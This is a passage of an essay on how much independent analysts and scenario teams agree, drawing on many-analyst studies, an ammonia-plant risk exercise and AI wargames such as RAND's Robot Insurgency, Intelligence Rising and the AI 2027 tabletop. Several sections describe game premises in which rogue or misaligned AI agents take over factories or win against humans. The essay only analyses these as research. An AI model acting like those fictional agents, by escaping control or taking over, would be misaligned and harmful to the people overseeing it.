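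The percentages in the table compare each analyst with the original paper, so they don't show how much the analysts agreed with one another. The median effect was 0.43 in the original papers and 0.35 in the reanalyses. If the original authors had tended to report their most impressive result, all five analysts' estimates could have fallen outside the band and still agreed with one another. Aczel and colleagues also compared the analysts directly, and in 81% of the studies the analysts did not all report the same statistic. This is a strict test, because values had to match to two decimal places. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates also tended to be wider for observational studies than for experiments.

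The evidence on skill is better than in the football study, though still incomplete. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result, but most placed themselves near the top of the scale, so there is little evidence about beginners. Other researchers checked whether the methods were acceptable, and conclusions were, if anything, slightly less consistent among the analyses they rated highest.

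Aczel and colleagues could not test how much the wording of the claims mattered. Each claim described a single effect and its direction, and they deliberately phrased it in terms of concepts instead of statistics. This resembles how people ask questions in practice, but analysts had to decide how to measure the concepts, and some may have measured different things.

### Why verdicts agreed more often than estimates

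A verdict usually depends on whether an estimate is above or below a threshold. Suppose analysts say "yes" to a claim when their estimate is above 0.2, and their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the average estimate is 0.5, about 98% of analysts will say yes, although only 26% will be within 0.05 of the average. If the average is 0.2, the verdicts will split evenly, even though the estimates are no more spread out.

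Most of the claims in Aczel and colleagues' study probably resembled the first case, because each began as a statistically significant result in a published paper. The immigration study was closer to the second. Its estimates clustered around zero, where a small difference could change whether a result was significant or whether it was positive or negative.

In an ecology study, Gould and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to analyse one of two datasets. The first was used to test whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and the second whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. For the nestlings, the average effect was clearly negative, though individual estimates ran from strongly negative to around zero and a few were significantly positive. For the seedlings, the average was close to zero and most estimates were small, but about a third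 were significant in one direction or the other. A reader who saw only one randomly chosen team's result would probably have learned the right direction for the nestlings, but might have concluded that grass cover harms seedlings, helps them or has no effect.

Verdicts are also easier to match by chance than estimates, because Aczel and colleagues allowed only three verdicts, while an estimate could take many values outside the narrow band. A correction for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would not help here. Every original paper claimed an effect, so the 74% is the share of analysts who also found one, and kappa would be zero whether that share was 30% or 90%. To learn whether analysts agreed because the data were clear or because they tend to confirm what they read, researchers would have to include claims known to be false.

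Differences between the two tasks also weaken the comparison a little. There were 504 verdicts but only 396 usable estimates, and an analyst could base a verdict on several analyses but submitted only one number for the estimate. The gap between 74% and 34% is therefore partly a product of the design, and it would change with the width of the band.

### What carries over to scenarios

Scenario builders have no equivalent of the shared dataset. A brief on AI risk can include forecasts, incident reports and technical papers, but nobody can run a regression on these to calculate the chance of a catastrophe by 2032. There is also no standard estimate like Cohen's *d* for comparing one team's scenario with another's. The 74% and 34% therefore don't predict how often two scenario teams would agree.

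The events that scenario teams describe probably differ more than data analysts' results do, because scenario teams have more to decide. The analysts in Aczel and colleagues' study received a specific claim, the data and a published answer, whereas Teams A and B received a question and chose driving forces that did not overlap.

The argument is weaker for recommendations, which are more like verdicts. Suppose a government should put inspectors inside AI companies if the chance of losing control of AI is above 1%. Three teams that put the chance at 3%, 10% and 30% would all recommend inspectors, even though their highest estimate is ten times their lowest. But two teams with estimates of 0.8% and 1.2% would give opposite advice despite nearly agreeing on the risk. An official who wants to know whether the choice of team matters should ask each one how much its estimate would have to change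 before its advice did.

This works only if the teams use the same threshold. Many statisticians follow a convention about what counts as significant, yet the teams in Breznau and colleagues' study still interpreted their results differently. AI strategists have no such convention. One team might want inspectors at a 1% risk and another only at 10%, so they could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do.

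The lesson about wording applies more directly to AI risk scenarios. Kowall and colleagues worded their question carefully, yet more than a third of their groups answered a somewhat different one. Teams A and B likewise used "catastrophe" to mean different things. The government would have to check that both teams answered the same question before treating their reports as rival answers.

Published scenarios may also influence new ones, much as the original papers may have influenced the analysts in Aczel and colleagues' study. Two teams that have read *AI 2027* could describe similar futures for that reason alone, or one of them might avoid its plot to seem original.

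Errors would be harder to find in scenarios. Breznau and colleagues reran every team's code, and some teams changed their results or verdicts after learning of mistakes. Nobody can rerun Team A's story, so if the team misread a report in the folder, the government could easily mistake the error for a difference of judgement.

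## How far analysts differ when they also construct the case

Analysts who share a dataset start from the same numbers, but scenario builders have to create most of their material before they can analyse it. Studies in which teams both created and analysed their material are therefore a closer comparison. Few such studies exist, and they come from fields as different as social psychology and ammonia storage.

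### Designing the experiment

Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, put five research questions to 15 teams of psychologists and let each team design its own experiments. The questions included whether people trust negotiators less if they open with an extreme offer, and whether people admit to having automatic negative reactions to minority groups. Up to 13 teams worked on each question, producing 64 designs in all. The teams did not know what earlier, unpublished studies had found. The organisers then randomly assigned about 7,500 online participants to the designs, so differences between the results could not come from differences between the people tested.

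For four of the five questions, different designs gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even the narrowest range of estimates ran from a Cohen's *d* of −0.37 to +0.26. Chance explained only 1% to 24% of the variation among designs, depending on the question.

The designs disagreed much more on some questions than on others, though. *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2019), a poster on the same project, reports that seven of the 13 designs on prejudice significantly supported the original finding and five significantly contradicted it. On negotiation, 12 designs significantly supported the original finding and none contradicted it. Someone who hired one team would have learned the right answer about negotiation from almost any team, but would have had nearly even odds of getting either answer about prejudice.

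The form of the questions may explain part of this. The prejudice question is whether people agree overall with certain statements, so a team that words its statements more harshly will get less agreement. The negotiation question compares two groups who see different offers, and clumsy wording affects both. If the same holds for AI scenarios, teams should agree more on whether inspectors would reduce the chance of a loss of control than on how large that chance is.

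Landy and colleagues then ran all 64 designs again on a second sample of about the same size. The new effects tended to be somewhat smaller, but the two sets of results correlated at 0.92, and designs again contradicted each other on three of the five questions. A team that repeated its own experiment would therefore usually have got a similar answer and might have become more confident in it, without learning that another team's design produced an effect in the opposite direction.

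The question that a design addressed accounted for about 40% of the variance in effect sizes (with an interval from 15% to 86%). The identity of the team accounted for none that the researchers could detect, so no team showed a general tendency to find large effects. In the variance model, the analyst term was close to zero but the remainder was large, because results depended on the particular design a team chose for a particular question. A government could not correct for these differences by learning which teams usually exaggerate. Screening out weak work would not help much either, since removing the 18 designs that independent scientists rated least informative left the overall results much the same.

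Scientists could partly predict the effect of a design. When Landy and colleagues showed the materials to 141 of them, their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects the designs later produced. They could also predict, though less well, which designs for the same question would produce larger effects. But their average forecasts varied much less than the results did, with a standard deviation of 0.10 against 0.56, partly because averaging many guesses removes the extremes. An outsider could probably make a similar prediction about Team B, guessing from its choice of open-weight models as a driving force that its catastrophe would involve someone misusing one.

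These experiments may understate how much designs can differ. The organisers recruited teams through their own professional networks and allowed only short online questionnaires.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Safety engineers work more like scenario builders. They start with a description of an industrial site, work out what could go wrong, and trace each accident from its cause to its victims. Between 1988 and 1990, an exercise compared analyses by 11 teams from several European countries. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that the results differed enormously but that the organisers could not examine the reasons in enough detail.

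The European Commission helped fund a second attempt, called ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes its results. Seven teams, including a British regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes, analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a network of pipes, and places for ships and trucks to unload. All seven teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could question the staff, and the organisers sent the answers to every team.

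Each team first made its own list of possible accidents. Some started from a major release and worked backwards to its causes, some asked what would happen if each component failed, and others went through the plant with a checklist based on past accidents. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazards.

That is the most encouraging result in the project, but there are reasons to expect less from AI scenarios. A plant has a limited number of tanks and pipes, and a team that goes through them one by one will find the large ones. A brief on AI risk includes no such inventory, and there are no past AI catastrophes to build a checklist from. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against extending the result to accident prevention, because the teams' methods differed greatly in how well they could reveal causes and ways to prevent them.

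### How often each accident would happen

To compare estimates, the organisers asked the teams to assess 11 accidents from one team's list. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents. The last column gives the ratio after a later round in which the organisers set some of the assumptions.

| Accident | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Ratio | Ratio with shared assumptions |
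|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |

One team of experienced analysts estimated that a 10-inch pipe would break about once in 2,500 years, while another estimated once in 50 million years for the same pipe.

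The six teams agreed better on the order of the accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues report "good consensus" on the ranking and full agreement that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely accident. The second claim is slightly too strong, since one team in their table gives the 10-inch pipe a lower frequency. Four teams ranked the ship unloading arm accident as the most likely.

All six teams gave a frequency for eight of the accidents. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of teams on those eight is 0.62, with individual pairs ranging from 0.24 to 0.98. Much of that agreement comes from the truck's tank, which all six teams ranked last. Without it, the average falls to 0.42. The teams agreed less about the top of the ranking, which is what a plant manager with money to prevent one accident needs to know.

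The seventh team used a deterministic method, which counted how many independent failures each accident would require instead of calculating its frequency. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of what most of the others had found. Lauridsen and colleagues say that its ranking can't be compared with the others, because a count of safety barriers doesn't show how strong each barrier is. The objection is fair, but if the other six teams were right, a town council that had hired only the seventh would still have worried about the wrong accident.

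### Two assumptions about one pipe

The project's tables make it possible to reconstruct some of the estimates. A simple way to estimate how often a pipe will break is to multiply its length by a failure rate per metre and by the share of the year in which it is in use. For the 10-inch pipe, Team 4 counted 100 metres in use for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours. Team 5 counted 800 metres in constant use. Their failure rates were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.88 breaks per 10 million metres a year:

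Team 4: 100 × (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) × 20/8,760 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸

Team 5: 800 × (0.88 × 10⁻⁷) × 1 = 7.0 × 10⁻⁵

These match the figures the teams gave, apart from some rounding by Team 4. Team 5's result is about 3,000 times as high. Pipe length contributes a factor of 8 and time in use a factor of 438. Neither factor depends on how metal fails, the part of the problem that requires an expert.

Team 3 gave the highest estimate even though it assumed only 10 metres of pipe, because it thought the main danger was something hitting the pipe from outside. Correcting the lengths alone would therefore not have brought the teams' estimates together.

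In the later round, the organisers told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6. The more precise brief can't explain the whole reduction, because Team 3 had used those two values from the start and its estimate still fell by a factor of almost 90. The teams had compared their results at a workshop before this round, so some of them may have reconsidered other judgements too.

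Sharing assumptions helped very little for the truck unloading arm. Team 3 split that accident into four possible causes, including a faulty connection and a truck moving unintentionally. Published failure data existed for only one of the four, so the team guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Its figure was much higher than anyone else's because it had thought of more ways for the arm to fail. AI scenario builders face the same lack of data for nearly every step they describe.

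The new assumptions also reduced agreement about which accident was least likely. Team 5's estimate for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold, and only four of the six teams still rated that accident the least likely.

Lauridsen and colleagues regard some of the early disagreement as a flaw in the exercise, because analysts working for a real client would have had more contact with the people who run the plant. They are probably right, and anyone could have measured the length of the pipe, but nobody can take an equivalent measurement for a catastrophe in 2032.

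One team's report would also have given readers little warning that other teams might disagree. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Amendola described in 1986, the error ranges teams gave for their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between teams. For example, a team might say its figure could be wrong by a factor of three when another competent team would have given a figure 100 times as high. A team's error range covers only what the team is unsure about, so it leaves out the choices the team made without considering an alternative.

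### What "catastrophic" meant, and how much land it covered

During the first phase, the organisers also noticed that "catastrophic event" and "likely event" meant different things to different teams. This affected the calculations when all the teams had to assess a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, so ammonia could escape only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One assumed that 40% of the roof failed.

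The teams then calculated the distance at which the ammonia would still kill 1% of people exposed to it for half an hour. In the least favourable weather, their answers for this tank ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues gave the definition of the accident five stars for its importance to the final uncertainty, more than any other factor. Teams A and B had the same problem defining "catastrophe" before they began their scenarios.

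Gaps in scientific knowledge also mattered. When refrigerated ammonia spills from a ship onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their distances ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Planners use these distances to help decide where people may build. France, for example, uses the distance at which an accident could kill. For a break in one of the pressurised tanks, Team 5 estimated that distance at 570 metres and Team 3 at 3,800 metres. A circle with the larger radius covers 44 times as much land, a difference that could decide whether a village is allowed to grow.

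Dutch planners instead draw a line where a permanent resident would face a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying from an accident at the plant. Five teams produced comparable figures, with average distances from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest area inside the line was only about four times the smallest. How much the choice of team matters therefore depends partly on the planning rule. Lauridsen and colleagues add that teams could differ from each other by more than the two types of method do.

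On a simpler question, all six teams agreed that the plant broke a Dutch rule limiting how often an accident may affect a given number of people. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit is 10 people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. The organisers had made the question easy by inventing an unusually crowded neighbourhood. With fewer people nearby, some estimates might have fallen below the limit, and the teams might have disagreed.

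In a later exercise, nine European partners assessed the risks of an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station, each using its usual method. Ham, Marangon and colleagues reported in 2011 that both the numbers and the conclusions varied widely, which suggests that the ASSURANCE result was not unusual.

### Six readers of one conversation

Engineers can compare numbers, but readers of a tabletop exercise mostly work from notes of what people said. The closest evidence on how much such readers differ is a small 1997 study by the sociologist David Armstrong and colleagues, *The Place of Inter-Rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. They asked six researchers to identify the themes in the same focus-group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

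How analysts frame a theme can matter more than which themes they find. Suppose two readers of Team A's game both report that the players did not trust the AI company. One says this distrust caused the crisis and recommends inspectors, while the other calls it a symptom of a government that lacks its own experts and recommends hiring some. Someone who compared only their lists of themes would count this as agreement. Armstrong and colleagues' study used only one transcript and six readers, which is too few to show how often analysts agree on themes but differ in this way.

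### Listing the risks of AI products

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to AI risks. It uses the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which people write a subject in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

The study covered four AI products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that connects people who want to die with services that would help them. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels individually. In each group, 24 people worked without help and 18 could ask an AI model for suggestions. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, play six characters whose attitudes to AI ranged from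 alarmed to enthusiastic. They repeated this 30 times for each product.

The AI characters mostly described failing institutions, such as courts overloaded with lawsuits about griefbots or conflicting regulations in different countries. Laypeople described threats to individuals, who might lose their jobs or lose touch with reality. Politics and the economy were missing from the human lists, and the AI lists contained almost nothing about the environment.

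Seven senior specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, reviewed the AI lists for the three less mature products. They found the lists broad but added 19 risks they thought were missing. One was electronic waste from discarded toys. Another, which a teacher might think of quickly, was that a child might tell the toy about being abused and the message would never reach a school or the police.

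The AI characters produced more risks than people did. With duplicates removed, an average run gave 27 to 47 risks, depending on the product. Experts without AI help listed 7 to 17 per product, and laypeople listed 14 to 20. With AI help, experts listed 23 to 32.

Fröhling and colleagues mainly compare the lists by topic, scale and tone. They do not count how many individual risks the groups shared, so a Jaccard index cannot be calculated from their results. The topics overlapped somewhat. Social risks were the largest category in the AI lists for every product, at 42% to 78%, and made up 86% of the risks people listed for the chatbot and 89% for the griefbot. But for the assisted-dying app, 45% of the risks people listed were legal.

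The mix of topics, the same broad measure, was more than 95% similar from one AI run to another. But there were only six topics, and most risks fell under just one, so two runs could score almost as high without sharing any risks. The number of distinct risks kept rising until about the twentieth run, so any one run left out risks that others found.

### Who judged the lists

Experts judged 93% of the risks the AI listed to be systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society. For risks listed by people working without AI, the share was usually between 12% and 43%, although it reached 100% for the experts' list on the assisted-dying app.

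The comparison is less solid than it looks because 170 experts rated the AI's risks and a different 120, who may have been stricter, rated the human ones. The seven leaders rated both kinds but disagreed with each other. On the AI's list for the assisted-dying app, one leader judged 58% of the risks systemic and another judged 92%. The AI's risks may also have been rated systemic more often because it tended to write that something would happen "globally" or "worldwide", which makes almost any problem sound systemic.

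The 30 runs measure variation within one set-up, so they don't show how much the results would differ if another research group had built it. Fröhling and colleagues made several choices that changed the output. In a pilot without the six attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks, so the researchers added optimistic characters for balance. When they tried GPT-5, it produced about 122 consequences per run, 50% more than the model they chose. A team with a larger budget or fewer optimistic characters would have published a different list.

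Agreement among AI models may make a question look more settled than it is. When three of the researchers sorted 75 consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73. For three language models, it was 0.91. A government that measured disagreement by asking several models would have found less of it than exists among people who work together on the same project.

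### Which levels of agreement held up

Analysts agreed more about events than about the other three levels on which two scenarios can agree, as long as the events were described broadly. The engineers all found the main hazards, and Armstrong's readers found the same basic themes. The AI risk lists are a partial exception, because some omitted whole topics. If those results carry over, most competent teams given the government's brief would mention both loss of control and criminal misuse, even if they chose different ones for their main story.

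The analysts agreed much less about likelihoods. The engineers who used similar methods ranked accidents in a roughly similar order, but their frequency estimates could differ by a factor of thousands, and a different method reversed part of the ranking. Estimates of outcomes were also unreliable, as the distances for the ammonia cloud show. An AI scenario that gives a death toll probably deserves less confidence than one that only names the danger.

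Recommendations were the least predictable because they depended on the form of the decision. All six engineering teams would have told a Dutch official that the plant was too dangerous for its hypothetical neighbours, but they would have drawn very different boundaries on the map. For AI, that suggests first asking teams whether a government should act at all, and being more cautious about their answers on how far it should go. Only ASSURANCE compared complete analyses at all four levels, and it covered seven teams and one plant, so the order of the levels could easily be different for AI.

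## What repeated and parallel AI scenario exercises show

Organisers have run AI exercises hundreds of times, nearly always by giving new players an existing scenario. No study seems to have compared the conclusions of full AI risk scenarios that independent teams built from the same brief. The Futures Wheel study came close, but its participants listed the consequences of a product and did not write scenarios. The builder's role matters most to a government wondering whether another team would have told it something different. But the evidence about builders is weaker than the evidence about players. It is indirect and comes mainly from games and scenario sets that different organisations made for their own purposes.

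### Four groups and one cyberattack

RAND's Robot Insurgency, a game about rogue AI agents, is the best documented of these exercises. Players first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are taking over factories around the world. Smith and colleagues ran the game four times in 2025, with quite different groups.

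| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Everyone in run 4 had worked in government, while nine of the 12 players in run 3 were junior analysts. If background strongly affects what players ask for, these two runs should differ the most. The published findings don't show whether they did, because Smith and colleagues sometimes report how many runs an issue came up in, but never which ones.

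Smith and colleagues list 19 issues, capabilities and plans that mattered to the players. At least nine came up in all four runs, including ways to shut down vulnerable machines, backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China. How the public might react and what the government should tell people each came up in only two runs. Secure communications came up in one. The researchers give no clear count for the rest.

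Four runs are too few to show that nearly every group would raise an issue. Even if only half of all such groups would raise it, there is a 6% chance that all four would (0.5⁴). Every group discussed who was behind the attack and how to prevent another, but the scenario prompted them to, so this is little evidence about the players. The scenario did not prompt them to discuss the public's reaction, which came up in only two runs, so whether a group raised it may depend more on who was playing.

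Some differences may also come from the facilitators. Players in two runs raised concerns about civil rights and the security of shutdown switches, but both runs included a discussion of what someone could have done before the crisis. The other groups might have raised the same concerns if someone had asked.

The players' answers about blame are more informative, because the response they wanted depended on who had launched the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks, which a president could hardly do while mobilising against China.

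One uncertain fact therefore reversed the advice, much as one entry in the cross-impact table changed which future was worst for Team A. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected each culprit, so we can't tell whether officials and analysts tended to suspect different ones. In the second turn, the builders ended the argument by announcing that AI agents were to blame. Another research team could have blamed China instead, and its players would probably have asked for more deterrence and fewer talks with Beijing.

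Players found some measures they would take no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, but these changes make the runs harder to compare. Only RAND's own analysts drew findings from the notes, so a government can't tell whether the notes support all 19 items or whether some reflect what RAND expected to find.

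### Players who bring their conclusions with them

In another RAND game, players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

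Players also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought the government had. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. In a two-hour game, players may argue about the response without realising that they mean different things by "AGI".

When opinions are divided like this, chance affects what a group recommends. Suppose 40% of the people RAND might invite put safety first, and each group has 12 players. About 16% of groups would have a majority that puts safety first, 18% would be evenly split, and 66% would have a majority that doesn't. A reader who saw the results of only one game could easily mistake the views of the people invited for those of American officials in general.

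More runs help with this problem. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. If all ten groups had raised an issue, probably at least three-quarters of such groups would raise it, since an issue that 74% of groups raise has only a 5% chance of coming up in all ten runs.

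The players' recommendations again depended on prior judgements. They disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them altogether, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Even so, the capability they most wanted was better disease surveillance and early warning. Agreement on this is plausible, because early warning of a pandemic is useful on either view of AI. But the summary gives one priority for all ten groups together, so it is hard to tell whether all ten supported surveillance or, for example, six were enthusiastic and four indifferent.

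### Three European governments

RAND Europe, the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed a game in which the players' nationality varied between sessions. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the game, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional state-funded model, for cyberattacks. Then a rival open-weight model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards.

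In all three sessions, officials mainly debated when the attacks amounted to a national crisis, whether to turn against a company the state had backed, and how to prevent the misuse of open-weight models. The last two issues were part of the scenario's plot, so the fact that they came up in both Berlin and Paris is little evidence about either government.

The debate about thresholds depended less on the plot and seems to be the more useful finding. Without agreed triggers, officials spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. The American players faced a similar dilemma over China, although the two games had different culprits.

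Shamir and colleagues refer to six dominant issues in their summary but list seven. This is probably a slip, and an easy one to make, because protecting infrastructure and preventing misuse could count as one issue or two. A researcher who compared exercises by counting their themes would first have to get all the readers to divide the themes in the same way.

The American and European players made some of the same requests. Both wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems for themselves, better protection for critical infrastructure, and channels for international cooperation set up before a crisis. This is decent evidence that such requests don't depend on the players' nationality, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on who builds the scenario, since both games use RAND's method and involve a cyberattack. RAND reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of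 simulations, and Rich Girven, one of its researchers, has announced plans to combine findings across scenarios. That could show which requests recur across different crises, although RAND chose all of them.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

A different group of researchers built Intelligence Rising, a game in which four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, teams choose policies and AI research to pursue, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator works out what happens. The game usually ends when someone reaches "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

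The players often behaved alike. Companies usually sided with their own governments, espionage was common, and when teams signed treaties to slow down, at least one usually cheated. No team ever delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. If 7% of games normally included such a delay, the chance of seeing none in 43 games would be only about 4%.

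This is one of the firmest findings about players in any AI exercise, and it is surprising because at least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI or AI governance. But the rules gave teams their own victory conditions, and the final turn left little time to negotiate. Some groups paused development before the final turn, which often prevented disaster. The result therefore applies to players who are about to win a race in a game designed around one.

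Governments also repeatedly acted slowly and mostly reacted to problems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. Players could have taken it but mostly didn't, so the finding is not entirely circular. Still, a builder who thinks governments regulate quickly would have written different rules and might have reported that companies struggle to keep up with regulation.

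The players' backgrounds also affected the games. People with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while people from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. When a Republican won the presidency, players portrayed the new leader in widely different ways, and agreements with other countries sometimes collapsed as a result.

Players tended to portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. The three facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, wrote that they had become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China; eight were fully remote. Many of the players came from the United States or Europe and were less comfortable in the Chinese roles. Chinese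 officials might have played their own government quite differently, so this finding is better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of how China would act.

### Dice, facilitators and readers

In Intelligence Rising, the ending usually depends on dice. When several teams deploy radically transformative AI in the same turn, each rolls separately for safety, and a single failure means the story ends badly. If two teams each have a 70% chance of success, both succeed only 49% of the time, so two groups of players who made the same decisions would often see opposite endings. A count of good and bad endings would therefore partly measure the odds the designers chose.

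Facilitators had a lot of discretion too. They differed slightly in how they handled decisions such as nationalising a company or judging whether an advanced AI was safe. They also shared lessons with each other, which probably made their games more alike over time.

The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons. They had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, each listed lessons separately before they met to sort the lists into common themes. That was a sensible precaution, but they published the merged themes without showing how many of them had listed each one separately. A theme that all three had listed would deserve more confidence than one that a single person had suggested and the others had accepted.

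The three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games, a total of 54, so between six and 11 of the 43 games must have had more than one facilitator. Comparing separate accounts by the facilitators of each of those games would have been a better test of how differently people interpret the same play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for other teams to build and run such games so that people can compare the results.

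### The *AI 2027* exercise and its offshoots

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has also run its own tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with players who included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group reports that most runs end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It says that cyberattacks happen in every run, some runs include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few lead to a world war.

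The group's website gives frequencies only as "most", "sometimes" and "a few", and there seems to be no public tally. With 30 runs, "a few" might mean 10%, but a player might reasonably read it as 20%. Chance also affects these outcomes. Steven Adler recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the person playing the AI begins with a dice roll, and in some versions chance determines whether the AI's goals are aligned. Two groups of players could therefore face different dangers before anyone has made a decision.

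Even without a tally, the results can be roughly compared with those of Intelligence Rising. Players steal AI secrets in both games. In around a third of the more recent games of Intelligence Rising, China moved against Taiwan mainly to gain control of its chip factories, which is consistent with "sometimes" in the other game. The two teams wrote different rules and saw similar events, which is some evidence that the events do not depend on the details of either game. But both teams started from a race between the United States and China, and players in both games had read many of the same arguments about it.

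A change in the starting conditions can matter more. One participant played two variants of the *AI 2027* exercise. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an agreement to pause development. Humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. The participant's explanation was that China had much less leverage over the other countries. This is plausible, because the United States controlled more computing power and had more to offer in a deal, but with only one run of each variant, luck or the particular players could also account for the difference.

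*AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and other sentient beings, ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and then twice with scenarios about animal welfare. In the last run, in Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders from the animal movement took roles such as governments, AI companies and meat producers in a story about a Chinese system for farming chickens.

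The game was meant to test campaigns for animals, but the players kept returning to the AI race. The United States tightened controls on chip exports, a short pause in AI development collapsed, and China began stockpiling food for war. All three runs ended with the United States and China escalating, and by the final turns major war seemed close. The organisers wrote that next time they would make players focus more on animals.

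This result is only partly independent of the original game. New people wrote the scenario and the players cared about something else, but Sentient Futures kept much of the original game, and its acknowledgements include Eli Lifland and Jonas Vollmer of AI Futures Project. The similar endings may come from the shared rules or from what most people already believe about the two countries. Separating these explanations would require giving similar players a game with different rules.

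### Four published sets side by side

Written scenarios can be compared in a way that games cannot, because their builders worked separately and published the results. The table compares four of them on the four levels of agreement. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* appeared in July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*, and the other two followed in 2026.

| Scenarios | Events described | Likelihood | Outcome | Recommendation |
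|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One path, in which AI takes over AI research at a leading US company | Authors' best guess on the main points | Human extinction, or a successful shutdown of the misaligned AI | None intended |
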